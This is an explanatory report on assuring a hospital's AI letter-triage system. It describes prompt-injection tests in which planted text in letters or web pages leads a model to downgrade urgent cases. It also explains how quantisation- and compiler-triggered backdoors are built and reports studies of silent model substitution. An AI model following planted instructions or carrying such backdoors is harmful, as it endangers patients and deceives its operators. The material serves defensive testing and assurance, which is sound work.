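|---|---|---|
| Learned system with no guard | No guard | None |
| Conventional backup guard | Its own sensors, without learned software | Strong, for the hazards it can detect |
| Guard on the planned actions | The same learned perception as the main system | None, because both can miss the same object |
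| Guard on the planned actions, with two different perception systems | One picture built by both | Weak |
| The previous arrangement plus a conventional backup | As above, and the backup's own sensors | Strong for the backup's hazards, with fewer emergency stops |

A conventional backup is usually something like automatic emergency braking, which can be simple enough to assure but is crude. Braking doesn't help with every kind of accident, and sudden stops for false alarms are themselves dangerous. The main system may even have to avoid a safe manoeuvre because it would set off the brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a limiting system keeps the plant within a safe range so that emergency shutdown is rarely needed. In a car, a learned safety system could change lanes early to avoid an unidentified object, leaving the brakes as a last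 resort. The assurance case then only has to show that the learned layer makes emergency stops rare enough to be tolerable. It must separately address how far two different perception systems can be relied on to fail at different times.

Sometimes engineers can change the job so that the guard no longer needs learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a driverless shuttle bus that runs on a closed track instead of a shared road. The hospital could similarly require a clinician to look at every letter within three working days, whatever category the model chose, with an alarm for any overdue letter. A guard that checks whether each letter is in the right category would need another language model, which the same letter might mislead, but a guard that limits waiting time needs only a calendar. No hidden instruction could then delay a patient's first review beyond the limit without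 someone noticing. At 50,000 letters a year, clinicians would have about 200 to read each working day, which at one minute per letter takes more than three hours.

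## Testing, releasing and updating the whole system

The hospital's booking rules, data labels and waiting-time alarm protect patients only while the running system matches the one engineers tested. Over a year, the engineers will probably replace the model, edit the prompt, update the serving software and connect a new source of data. Any of these changes can make earlier test results irrelevant, and some can turn a harmless model into a harmful one.

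### Threat modelling across the pipeline

A single threat model for a whole system tends to be too general to test, so engineers break it down by part, noting what an attacker could gain from each, what access the attack would need and which control should stop it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, divide an AI system into learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environment and hardware. They argue that attackers' goals change once a system contains AI. An intruder who used to want an administrator's password may now want to slow the model down, swamp staff with false alarms or quietly lower the model's accuracy. A security team that watches only for stolen passwords and copied files could miss these attacks.

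It helps to start from a harm and work backwards, as the table does for the hospital's first concern, that an urgent case waits too long.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Control that should stop it | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text in a letter | An email account | Clinician's review within three working days | Results with hostile test letters, and the alarm's history |
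| A scanned letter that the page classifier labels as a form | An email account | Sending every page of a new referral to the urgency model | A count of pages that skipped the model |
| A category changed after the model has answered | Control of the inference server | Accepting connections only from the gateway | Regular comparison of the model's logged answers with the queue |
| Relabelled letters in the training archive | A clerk's account | A second person's approval for label changes | The record of label changes |

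The last column is usually the hardest to fill in. A hospital may have documented a sensible control but have nobody checking whether it still works.

Google's *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, gives similar advice. It recommends keeping an inventory of data, models, tools and systems, building a threat model informed by what real attackers are doing, and carrying out regular end-to-end reviews. It singles out data-preparation tools built in-house, which often lack strong security and which a team might overlook when making the inventory.

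### A penetration test with a harmful outcome as its goal

In a penetration test, a system's owner authorises people to try to break into it under agreed rules. Their goal is usually to gain access they shouldn't have, such as control of a server. Someone who misleads a model with an ordinary letter gains no such access, so a system that harms patients could pass a conventional test.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a wider definition of a successful penetration test. Testers succeed if, under a stated threat model, they can feasibly make an AI system behave in a way that violates an operational objective, which is an outcome the system must preserve. Breaking into a server is still one way to cause a violation. A wrong answer from the model counts only if the testers also show how an attacker could cause it and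 which objective it violates.

The proposal's worked example is an assistant that ranks security alerts for a company's analysts. Its objective is that nobody downgrades or closes a serious incident without good evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker can't log in anywhere, but can publish a web page that the assistant will look up. The page contains instructions for automated systems to treat related alerts as false. The testers first run the alert without the planted text to confirm that the assistant escalates it, then repeat the run many times with the text in place. For each run they record the model and prompt versions, the retrieved documents, the tool permissions, the sampling settings and the final state of the ticket.

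At the hospital, the objective could be that a clinician sees every possibly urgent letter within a day. Suppose testers send 40 letters describing urgent cases with invented patients, each containing hostile text. The model ranks 12 as routine, a nurse skimming the queue moves nine of those up, and the other three wait for more than a day. The attack success rate is 30 per cent for the model alone but 7.5 per cent for the whole system. With only 40 letters, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the system's rate is wide, from about 1.6 to 20 per cent.

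The testers can then combine routes. On the next attempt they also send 300 routine, plausible referrals on the same morning, so the nurse has less time for each letter and catches only three of the 12. The attack now succeeds nine times in 40, or 22.5 per cent, although the model performed as before. A benchmark that feeds the model one input at a time can't reveal this. The hospital would have to agree on limits beforehand, because 300 false referrals on a working day could delay real patients. Testing on a copy of the system, with volunteers in the nurse's role, would be safer but somewhat less realistic.

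Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five possible results:

| Result | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Hostile letters repeatedly leave an urgent case unseen for more than a day |
| Conditional penetration | This happens only when 300 other letters arrive that morning |
| Behavioural susceptibility | Hostile text lowers the category, but the nurse always corrects it |
| Model failure unrelated to security | The model misranks an honest letter, and no attacker could cause the error |
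| No observed penetration | No attempt succeeds under the stated threat model |

Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that the last result doesn't establish security in general. Their definition is useful, but it depends on the owner writing the right objectives before the test. If the hospital forgot to list fair treatment of the queue, testers could push a patient to the front and still report no penetration. The proposal also sets no fixed success rate for a finding to count, because the threshold depends on how severe the harm is. That seems right, since one leaked record in a hundred attempts may matter more than ten misranked letters that a nurse corrects.

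The nurse in this example also had a role in detection, which a good whole-system test measures along with prevention. Grzelak and colleagues describe how Google's red team, staff who attack the company's own systems, does this. Analysts who follow real attackers pass the attackers' methods to the red team, which uses them in exercises against AI products and other systems. The exercises show whether the staff responsible for detection notice the attack and can stop it. Google then turns the findings into automatic checks, freeing the red team to look for new kinds of attack.

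Grzelak and colleagues warn that a few favourable test runs are weaker evidence about a language model than about ordinary software, because the same prompt can produce different answers. They suggest placing a filter with fixed rules around the model, since engineers can test the filter separately and predictably. Their account describes how the teams work, so readers can't use it to judge how much harm the work prevents.

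### When rounding the weights switches on a backdoor

A test result applies to the system that the testers attacked, and the running model can differ from it even if nobody has retrained anything. The most common difference comes from quantisation, the rounding of weights to fewer digits. As *AGENTQ* (2026) notes, popular serving programs have reduced it to a single setting. An attacker who publishes a model can exploit this in three steps:

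1. Train the model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, calculate the range of values that round to the same number. If the rounding step is s and the rounded weight is ŵ, the range runs from ŵ − s/2 to ŵ + s/2. With a step of 0.1, every value between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3.
3. Train the model to behave well again, but keep every weight inside its range.

The published model now behaves well at full precision. When a customer rounds its weights, each one takes the same value that rounding the misbehaving model would give, which undoes the third step. The rounding triggers the misbehavior, so the input needs no special string.

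In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) used this method on two translation models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The attack made the models swap the words for friend and enemy when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. The table shows how often this happened in a test set of 1,000 messages. It also gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

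| Model | Number format | Friend and enemy terms reversed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 16-bit, as published | 0% | 22.9 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 56.0% | 17.3 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit (NF4) | 82.3% | 17.2 |
| M2M100 | 16-bit, as published | 0% | 33.4 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83.3% | 27.1 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit (NF4) | 85.0% | 31.3 |

A customer who tested only the published files would have found no reversals. The rounded models also scored two to six BLEU points lower on translation, which a customer might have noticed by comparing scores before and after rounding. But the loss in the last row is small enough to be mistaken for the normal effect of rounding. Dardini and colleagues generated their messages from templates, and they acknowledge that such regular wording may make the attack easier to learn than it would be with real messages.

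The attacker also has to guess which format the customer will use. In a further test, Dardini and colleagues prepared the attack for 8-bit rounding and then applied other formats. NLLB-200 reversed 84 per cent of the terms in the intended format, 46 per cent in NF4, and 5 per cent in two other 4-bit formats. M2M100's rate fell from 86 per cent in the intended format to about 5 per cent in NF4. An unexpected format can therefore suppress such a backdoor, but a customer can't rely on this, because the NF4 figure for NLLB-200 rose from 46 to 72 per cent when the researchers left certain layers out of the third step.

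More complicated rounding methods don't prevent the attack either. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) adapted it to GGUF, a family of formats that many people use to run language models on their own computers. They tested three models in nine of these formats. The rounded models produced insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision versions, included content planted by the attacker 85.0 points more often, and refused harmless requests 30.1 points more often.

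The hospital fine-tunes its base model before rounding it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which might disrupt a backdoor that depends on their exact values, but it can also activate a backdoor. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an attack in which a harmless-looking model turns harmful after the customer trains it further. In the paper's own attack, the attacker publishes only an adapter, a small file of trained adjustments that a customer adds to a trusted model, and doesn't need to know how the customer has rounded that model. These attacks are a strong reason to repeat the security tests on the exact combination of files that will run.

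### A backdoor that the compiler completes

Before deployment, a compiler often translates a model into a faster program for a particular processor. It merges and reorders calculations, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled models with three widely used compilers and compared the outputs before and after. On 100 random inputs per setting, the outputs differed by less than a millionth and the model's decision never changed.

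An attacker can magnify even a difference that small. Many neural networks contain activation layers that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose a trigger in the image produces the value 2.000001 at such a layer in the original model and 2.000002 in the compiled one. The attacker subtracts a threshold between the two. The result is slightly negative in the original model, so it becomes zero, but slightly positive in the compiled model, so it passes through. The attacker trains the remaining layers to give a chosen answer whenever they receive that positive value.

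Chen and colleagues did this with six image classifiers, on an ordinary processor and a GPU, using unmodified compilers. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in 0.6 to 10.8 per cent of cases, about the rate expected by chance for models with 10 to 200 classes. After compilation, the rate rose to between 96.6 and 100 per cent. Four backdoor detectors detected nothing unusual in the uncompiled models.

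On ordinary images, the compiled models gave almost exactly the same answers as the originals. Comparing the two versions on ordinary inputs would therefore fail here, though it might have exposed Dardini's translation models. Testers would need to search for hostile inputs to the compiled program, which is harder to inspect because compiled programs often lack the structure that analysis tools use.

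Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and, for 31 of them, found inputs whose answer changed when the model was compiled. This is weaker evidence of danger, because the researchers looked for inputs on which the model's top two answers were almost tied, where any tiny disturbance can change the result. It does show that compilation can change the decisions of models nobody has tampered with. The hospital's page classifier, an image model, is the component most like those in the attack.

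### Silent changes behind an interface

A model with the same weights can also behave differently if someone changes the text supplied with each request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok answered users of the social network X under an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. In the hospital, an engineer could similarly alter the model's output by changing which lines of the patient's record it receives with each letter.

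If the hospital rented its model through a provider's interface, it might not know that the model had changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including fine-tuning, rounding, a new standing prompt and distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect such changes. Some providers will return the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely next tokens on request. Every hour, the researchers sent a prompt containing only the letter "x" and recorded these probabilities for one token of the answer. The values fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over two consecutive sets of 24 readings. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one service this way costs about 14 cents a year.

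Researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The combined observations cover about 43 years, so the average was just under one suspected change per service per year. Rates ranged from none in nearly seven years of combined observation at OpenAI to more than two a year at Fireworks. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are public.

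Nobody outside the providers can confirm these figures. Chauvin and colleagues counted only large shifts, and their method can't tell a new model from new hardware or software. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method is also easy to obstruct. Only 164 of 710 reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on that gateway, which blocks the one-token test there.

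A provider with something to hide is harder to catch than one that simply fails to announce updates. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways of detecting a cheaper substitute:

- A classifier trained on the models' writing can distinguish different model families about 98 per cent of the time, according to earlier work, but it was right only about half the time, no better than guessing, when the substitute was a rounded version of the same model.
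- A statistical comparison of answers worked for some larger models. It became useless when the provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the substitute.
- Standard question sets gave nearly equal scores. On one of them, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent at full precision and 77.8 per cent after rounding. A provider can also recognise a well-known question and send it to the genuine model.
- Asking the model what it is revealed at most its family and developer, and the provider can change that answer through the standing prompt.

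Probabilities gave a stronger signal, but only for customers who can run the genuine model for comparison. Even then, different hardware and software caused small discrepancies. Cai and colleagues regard remote attestation as the most robust solution, although it requires the provider's cooperation. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that is harder to evade because it uses natural questions and sends each only once, so an audit looks like normal traffic.

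Substitution does seem to happen in the least regulated part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined services that unofficially resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 tested, 11 failed a check of the model's identity, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. These figures are weak evidence about established providers, but they are a good reason not to buy a clinical model from a reseller.

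### Release control

Release control means that nothing reaches patients until named people have approved an exact, recorded configuration. For the hospital, that record should include:

- the hashes of the urgency model, the page classifier and any adapters;
- the number format, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor;
- the versions of the serving software and all packages;
- the prompt, the sampling settings and the fields taken from patient records;
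- the tool permissions, the booking rules and the limits for alarms.

The whole list gets one release number. A clinician responsible for the ranking and a security engineer responsible for the tests both approve the release. Neither should approve a change they made themselves. Both need deputies, because a fix for a serious flaw can't wait for someone to return from leave.

The hospital can decide in advance which tests each kind of change requires. Repeating every test after every change would be safest, but it would discourage staff from making small improvements or installing fixes promptly.

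| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| New base model, fine-tuning or adapter | Accuracy, adaptive attacks and the whole-system test |
| New number format, compiler or processor type | Accuracy and adaptive attacks on the converted file, with a letter-by-letter comparison against the unconverted one |
| New prompt or different record fields | Accuracy and adaptive attacks |
| New tool or permission | Booking and data rules, and the whole-system test |
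| Security fix for the serving software | A short set of letters and the access rules, with full tests within a week |
| Suspected change by an outside provider | Automatic booking off until accuracy and attack tests are complete |

These rules are a matter of judgement, and a hospital with more staff could reasonably set stricter ones. The row for prompts is strict because, in Roberts's tests, a longer prompt was enough to remove the advantage of larger models. Small changes can interact, so the hospital should repeat the whole-system test at least once a year even if no single change requires it.

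Rollback means returning to an earlier release when a new one causes trouble. The hospital has to restore the entire configuration, because nobody has tested the old model with the new prompt. Restoring an old release can also bring back old flaws. Smith and Ingram describe how the machine-learning library Keras added a safe mode for loading models but still ran older, vulnerable code for files in an older format, so an attacker could bypass the protection by supplying a file in that format. The hospital should keep a list of releases that nobody may restore, and practise a rollback before it needs one.

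### Logs, vulnerability reports and incidents

To investigate a misranked letter, the hospital needs to know what produced the ranking, so each log entry should contain the release number, the letter, the lines from the record, the model's answer, any tool requests, the monitor's decisions and later corrections by staff. These logs are as sensitive as the records, so only a few people should be able to read them, and the inference server should be able to add entries but not delete any.

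A log without a release number loses much of its value once the hospital retrains its model, because investigators can't tell which version produced the error. If a supplier withdraws a model that it runs on its own servers, the hospital can't repeat the ranking, and the log becomes the main evidence. With an open-weight model, the hospital can keep the old files and run the ranking again.

Vulnerability reports also need more detail for models than for ordinary software, where a report typically identifies the flawed versions and the maker then announces the version with the fix. A report on a model should include the letter, the number of attempts, the number of successes and the release or date. If the supplier retrains the model and the reported letter stops working, a slightly different letter might still work, so someone who knows about the fix should try to defeat it before the hospital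 closes the report. Withdrawing a model may not remove the weakness everywhere, because models that customers have fine-tuned from it may have the same weakness, and nobody can recall open weights that others have downloaded.

Fixes can take weeks even for conventional flaws, as they did for Vertex AI and Triton. Until a fix is ready, the hospital needs a way to reduce the danger, such as switching off automatic booking while the model continues to suggest categories.

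In an incident, staff would first stop the automatic actions, then preserve the logs and the state of the server, since restarting it could erase traces of the intruder. Clinicians would then re-rank every letter the affected release had handled. At 50,000 letters a year, a two-week problem would involve about 1,900 letters, or 32 hours of work at a minute each.

If the cause is poisoned training data, the hospital must return to a version trained before the first bad letter arrived or retrain without the bad letters, because deleting them from the archive doesn't change the model that learned from them. This is possible only if the hospital recorded which letters went into each version. If no safe version exists, or a supplier withdraws the model at short notice, clinicians have to rank all new letters themselves, and the hospital should know beforehand who would do it.

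### Evidence that these practices are followed and work

It is hard to say how many organisations work this way. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, reviewed thirteen frameworks for auditing AI and found that they rely on documents and lack the automation and continuous monitoring that fast-changing systems require. The review covers the instructions auditors receive, so actual practice could be better or worse. Lupo and colleagues also rated their own framework as ready for continuous monitoring, but they designed the benchmark themselves, so the rating needs independent confirmation.

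Most data on behaviour comes from related areas. PyPI's figures from the LiteLLM attack suggest that many installations take the newest version rather than one specified in a recorded configuration. Security warnings don't always change habits. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that models exploiting the same weakness in pickle files were still appearing a year later.

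The LiteLLM attack also provides the closest thing to a comparison of outcomes, because it did not affect users of the Docker image, which had fixed package versions. This is good evidence that fixed configurations protect against one kind of attack, but it doesn't show whether, or how often, retesting a model after each update prevents harm.

Counting incidents wouldn't answer that question reliably, because organisations with good logs notice more incidents and so may look less safe. A fairer study would plant the same faults in the updates of many organisations, with their consent, and compare how many each caught before release. Until then, the argument for retesting rests mainly on experiments like those of Dardini and Chen. These show that a tested model can change before deployment, but not that attackers often exploit this.

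### One update of the hospital's model

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model on six more months of letters and wants to round the weights from 16 bits to 4, so the new version can run on a cheaper GPU. The prompt, the record fields and the booking tool stay the same. Under the rules above, new weights require the accuracy, attack and whole-system tests, and because the format also changes, engineers must run those tests on the 4-bit file.

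They begin with 500 letters that clinicians have already ranked. The current release ranks 490 correctly, while the new model ranks 492 correctly at 16 bits and 486 at 4 bits. The letter-by-letter comparison is more worrying than the drop of four from the current release, which might seem acceptable in return for cheaper hardware. Rounding to 4 bits corrected three of the new model's errors but introduced nine, and in seven of those nine the model now ranks an urgent letter as routine.

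The totals alone don't prove that rounding did any damage. If rounding were equally likely to correct an error or introduce one, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15 per cent of the time. But the hospital decided beforehand that no release may turn a correctly ranked urgent letter into a routine one, so the approvers reject the 4-bit version.

The engineers then try 8 bits and find two disagreements, neither about an urgent letter. They still have to explain the seven errors, because Dardini's experiments show that changing the format can suppress a backdoor without removing it. If the seven letters share an unusual phrase or come from one practice, the engineers should search the new training letters for the same pattern. If the model's top two categories were nearly tied in all seven cases, ordinary rounding is a more likely cause than a backdoor.

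Next, testers attack the 8-bit version, with 50 tries per letter and full knowledge of the hospital's base model. They attack the current release in the same week with the same methods, because their tools have probably improved since last year and last year's score wouldn't be a fair comparison. The whole-system test follows, with its 40 urgent letters and a crowded morning. The engineers also test the booking rules, even though they haven't changed, because those tests take only minutes.

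If the approvers are satisfied, both releases rank every incoming letter for two weeks, about 1,900 in total, while only the current release affects the queue. If the releases disagree on 2 per cent of the letters, clinicians have 38 to judge, all real and more recent than the test set. The new release then takes over, and the hospital keeps the old one ready for a month. If a security fix for the serving software arrives during that month, engineers must apply it to both releases, or a rollback would restore the flaw.

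## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

By the time the new release goes live, the hospital has a file of test results, signatures, attestation reports, firewall settings and approvals. A board member who asks whether a stranger's letter could make a patient's record leave the hospital won't find the answer in any one of these documents. An assurance case is an argument that uses the documents together as evidence for an answer. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026).

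### Claims, argument steps and defeaters

An assurance case is structured as a tree. The top claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Subclaims branch out below it, and the bottom level is evidence from observations and experiments, such as a test report. Argument steps connect each level to the one above.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter version of the method that allows only five kinds of step:

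- Evidence incorporation goes from a document to the claim it directly supports, such as from a test log to "the tool refused all 200 forged referrals".
- Decomposition splits a claim into claims about parts, such as each route out of the hospital.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, such as the tested model file for the running one.
- Concretion makes a vague claim exact, for instance by defining "record".
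- Calculation derives one figure from others.

Bloomfield and Rushby want these steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims are. A decomposition into email, bookings and network connections is deductive only if those are all the routes. The case therefore needs a "side claim" that the list is complete, backed by its own evidence. If nobody can supply that evidence, the people writing the case have to mark the gap openly.

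A defeater is a reason why a step in the argument may fail. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim or doesn't quite apply to it. For example, a report of attacks on the 16-bit model is weak evidence if the hospital runs the 8-bit model. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as one letter that did get a record out. Whoever writes the case must answer each defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument.

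Bloomfield and Rushby set a standard called indefeasibility. Whoever writes the assurance case must have searched thoroughly for doubts, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion may remain. Small doubts can stay if someone has examined and accepted them. To help with the search, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the doubts, or defeaters, in publicly available cases into types, though nobody has yet tested the list with users.

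People who build a case for their own system tend to read the evidence in its favour. Assurance 2.0 counters this by comparing how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false. One measure of the weight of evidence is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Suppose the claim is that the hospital's model resists an attacker who adapts, and the evidence is that it passed a test with fixed attacks. A resistant model might pass with a probability of 0.95, but a weak one might still pass with a probability of 0.8, because adaptive attacks have broken many models that did well on fixed ones. The weight of this evidence is then 0.09. If the evidence is instead that a long adaptive search failed to break the model, with a probability of 0.9 for a resistant model and 0.2 for a weak one, the weight is 0.64. These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield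 and Rushby mostly advise using "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers. The hospital could use even a rough comparison to decide which test to fund.

### AMLAS, a method for the learned component

Assurance 2.0 applies to any system, while Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out a method specifically for machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages, each with an argument pattern for engineers to fill in.

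| Stage | What engineers must produce | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The system's safety requirements that fall on the learned component | Put urgent letters in the urgent category, given that a clinician sees every letter within three working days |
| Requirements | A measurable version for the model | Recognise at least 97% of urgent letters in every letter format |
| Data | Data requirements, the data itself and checks on it | Letters from every practice, including scans |
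| Learning | A model, internal tests and reasons for the design choices | The fine-tuned model and its settings |
| Verification | At least one independent test or proof for each requirement | Attack and accuracy tests on letters the developers have never seen |
| Deployment | Tests of the whole system, monitoring of assumptions and a log of erroneous behaviour | A trial beside the current release, and an alarm if a new letter format appears |

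The second stage is often the hardest, because it turns a concern about the world into a measurable requirement on a model. In Hawkins's driving example, a car must correctly locate pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the model, this means that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, make a similar link for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by camera. The model's error in estimating the distance to the centre line matters only through its effect on a system-level measure, the probability that the aircraft stays within its permitted offset. They caution that learned components can encounter conditions unlike their training data, and an attacker can create such conditions deliberately.

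Following AMLAS is a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence.

For the hospital's purposes, AMLAS has three gaps. It covers only the learned component and relies on the wider safety process to set the right requirements. It treats hostile inputs mainly as one kind of erroneous input, which engineers must record and the system must tolerate. It also requires a claim that the test platform sufficiently resembles the real one, but gives no guidance on how to support that claim. The backdoors activated by rounding and compilers exploit differences between the two platforms. AMLAS is therefore a good plan for the claim about ranking letters, but a case about leaked records needs much more evidence from outside the model.

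### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 letters pass through the system without a failure, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

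At 50,000 letters a year, that rate would still allow up to 50 failures annually. To support a rate below one a year, the hospital would need 150,000 failure-free letters, or three years of post. A single failure among the first 3,000 letters would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 630. The testers also have to count every failure. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass n tests if testers ignore the failures along the way, so the claim has to be that the system passed n successive trials and had no other failures.

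Failure-free operation is weak evidence about how a system will perform over longer periods. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will run for another n hours without failure are about even, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain in their report on assuring AI. For example, treating every failure rate as equally likely beforehand gives a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over a half. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate no worse than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about 10⁹ hours, or around 115,000 years. With 1,000 aircraft on test at once, it would still take more than a century.

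Aircraft makers avoid this problem by knowing how their systems work. If a system's design and construction give engineers good reason to be 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, then n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. Most of this assurance comes from the prior confidence, because a system with a 95 per cent chance of being faultless has at least a 95 per cent chance of running for any length of time without failure, even with no testing. After n failure-free hours, the worst-case chance of another n without failure rises to 98.7 per cent, and of another 10n to 96.4 per cent.

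Engineers might reach such confidence in a booking monitor a few hundred lines long, but nobody can claim it for a language model because its inner workings are too poorly understood. Testing a language model therefore can't do much better than 3/n.

The same reasoning allows a system to be introduced cautiously. A new system might need to run for only 10⁵ hours in its first year, which requires 10⁴ hours of testing given the prior confidence. Each year of good experience then supports running the system for another year. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the first day.

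All these sums are valid only if the trials are a random sample of real use, the testers recognise every failure, and the future resembles the past. These conditions are hard to meet. A software update can break the last one, so after changing the model the hospital can't simply add last year's 50,000 letters to this year's total.

### When an attacker chooses the letters

Random trials estimate the average chance of failure over the letters that usually arrive. An attacker sends the letter most likely to cause a failure among those he can find. We can infer almost nothing about this maximum chance from the average, and the two differ most when the system has a backdoor. If one letter in a million always causes a failure, a test with 3,000 random letters has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. The system will almost certainly pass the test, but an attacker who finds that letter will succeed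 every time he sends it.

Filling the test with hostile letters doesn't fix the calculation. If 3,000 letters from one attack program all fail, the bound of 1 in 1,000 on the success rate applies only to further letters from that program. GPT-5 Mini passed a smaller test of this kind, but the search attack usually defeated it.

The hospital could instead count each attacking team as one trial. If 30 independent teams all failed to break the system, it could infer that at most about 10 per cent of similar teams would succeed. But criminals differ from professional testers, their tools improve, and one successful attacker can share the method with others.

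The best reply is to design the system so that the attacker's choice of words doesn't matter. If the booking tool accepts only "urgent", "soon" or "routine" and never receives the letter, testers can try all three inputs. Their conclusion about the tool then covers every possible letter by logic, rather than by statistical inference from a sample. The ranking the tool receives still depends on the letter's wording.

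Where the words do matter, the hospital can limit the attacker's attempts and make a weaker claim. It could accept at most 20 letters a day from each registered practice, and claim only that an attacker with that many tries is unlikely to succeed. The open-weight base model weakens this claim, because an attacker can test letters on it without using up any of those tries.

A third reply is to notice attacks and fix the weakness before they do much harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches an argument that the added risk of large-scale harm from a model with safeguards stays below a threshold, because the developer will notice a rising risk and respond in time. It assumes the developer takes one month to react, and calls this figure an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's own cautious estimate.

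Reaction time has a large effect. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts a day, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 26 per cent over 30 days, but only 3 per cent over three days. Monitoring is more useful against delayed letters than against leaks, because a clinician can still see a delayed patient, but nobody can undo the leak of a record. Monitoring doesn't help against an attack that leaves no trace in the logs.

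### Defences that fail together

Suppose the hospital puts two filters in front of the model, and each misses 10 per cent of hostile letters. If the filters fail independently, 1 per cent of hostile letters get past both. But both may have learned from similar examples and so miss similar letters.

Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of each defence's failures that come from a cause defeating both at once. If p is the failure rate of each defence, then

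P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this gives 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6 per cent. The shared cause accounts for 2 percentage points of that. Adding a third filter with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 2.1 per cent, whereas keeping two filters and halving β would lower it to 1.8 per cent. It is therefore better to spend money on making the defences different than on adding similar ones.

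An attacker can make β larger by looking for letters that exploit the filters' shared weakness. If he sends only such letters, the second filter stops almost none of those that pass the first. Without evidence about how the filters fail together, the hospital can safely claim only the 10 per cent figure for a single filter, and only for attacks like those in the test.

Testers can get some of this evidence by sending the same letters to both filters. If each filter lets through 100 letters out of 1,000, about ten would get past both by chance. If 26 do, the filters are clearly not independent. This kind of testing becomes impractical for very low failure rates. Two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million, and confirming that figure would take about 300 million joint trials in which they never fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude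 that there is no feasible way to validate independence at this level, although testing can support modest confidence in it. Different systems also tend to fail together in situations that are simply hard.

Combining a filter with a fixed rule about email addresses gives better protection than combining two filters, because a misleading sentence can't change the rule. The filter and the rule can still fail together if they run on the same server and an intruder takes it over.

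### A case for one claim about the hospital

The board member's question leads to this top claim: "While release 14 is running, no letter sent to the referral address can cause text from a patient's record to leave the hospital." The attacker is an outsider who can send any letters and knows the base model and the whole design, but has no password and no accomplice on the staff. Attacks through stolen passwords or poisoned packages need separate assurance cases, but this case does cover a backdoor that a letter triggers.

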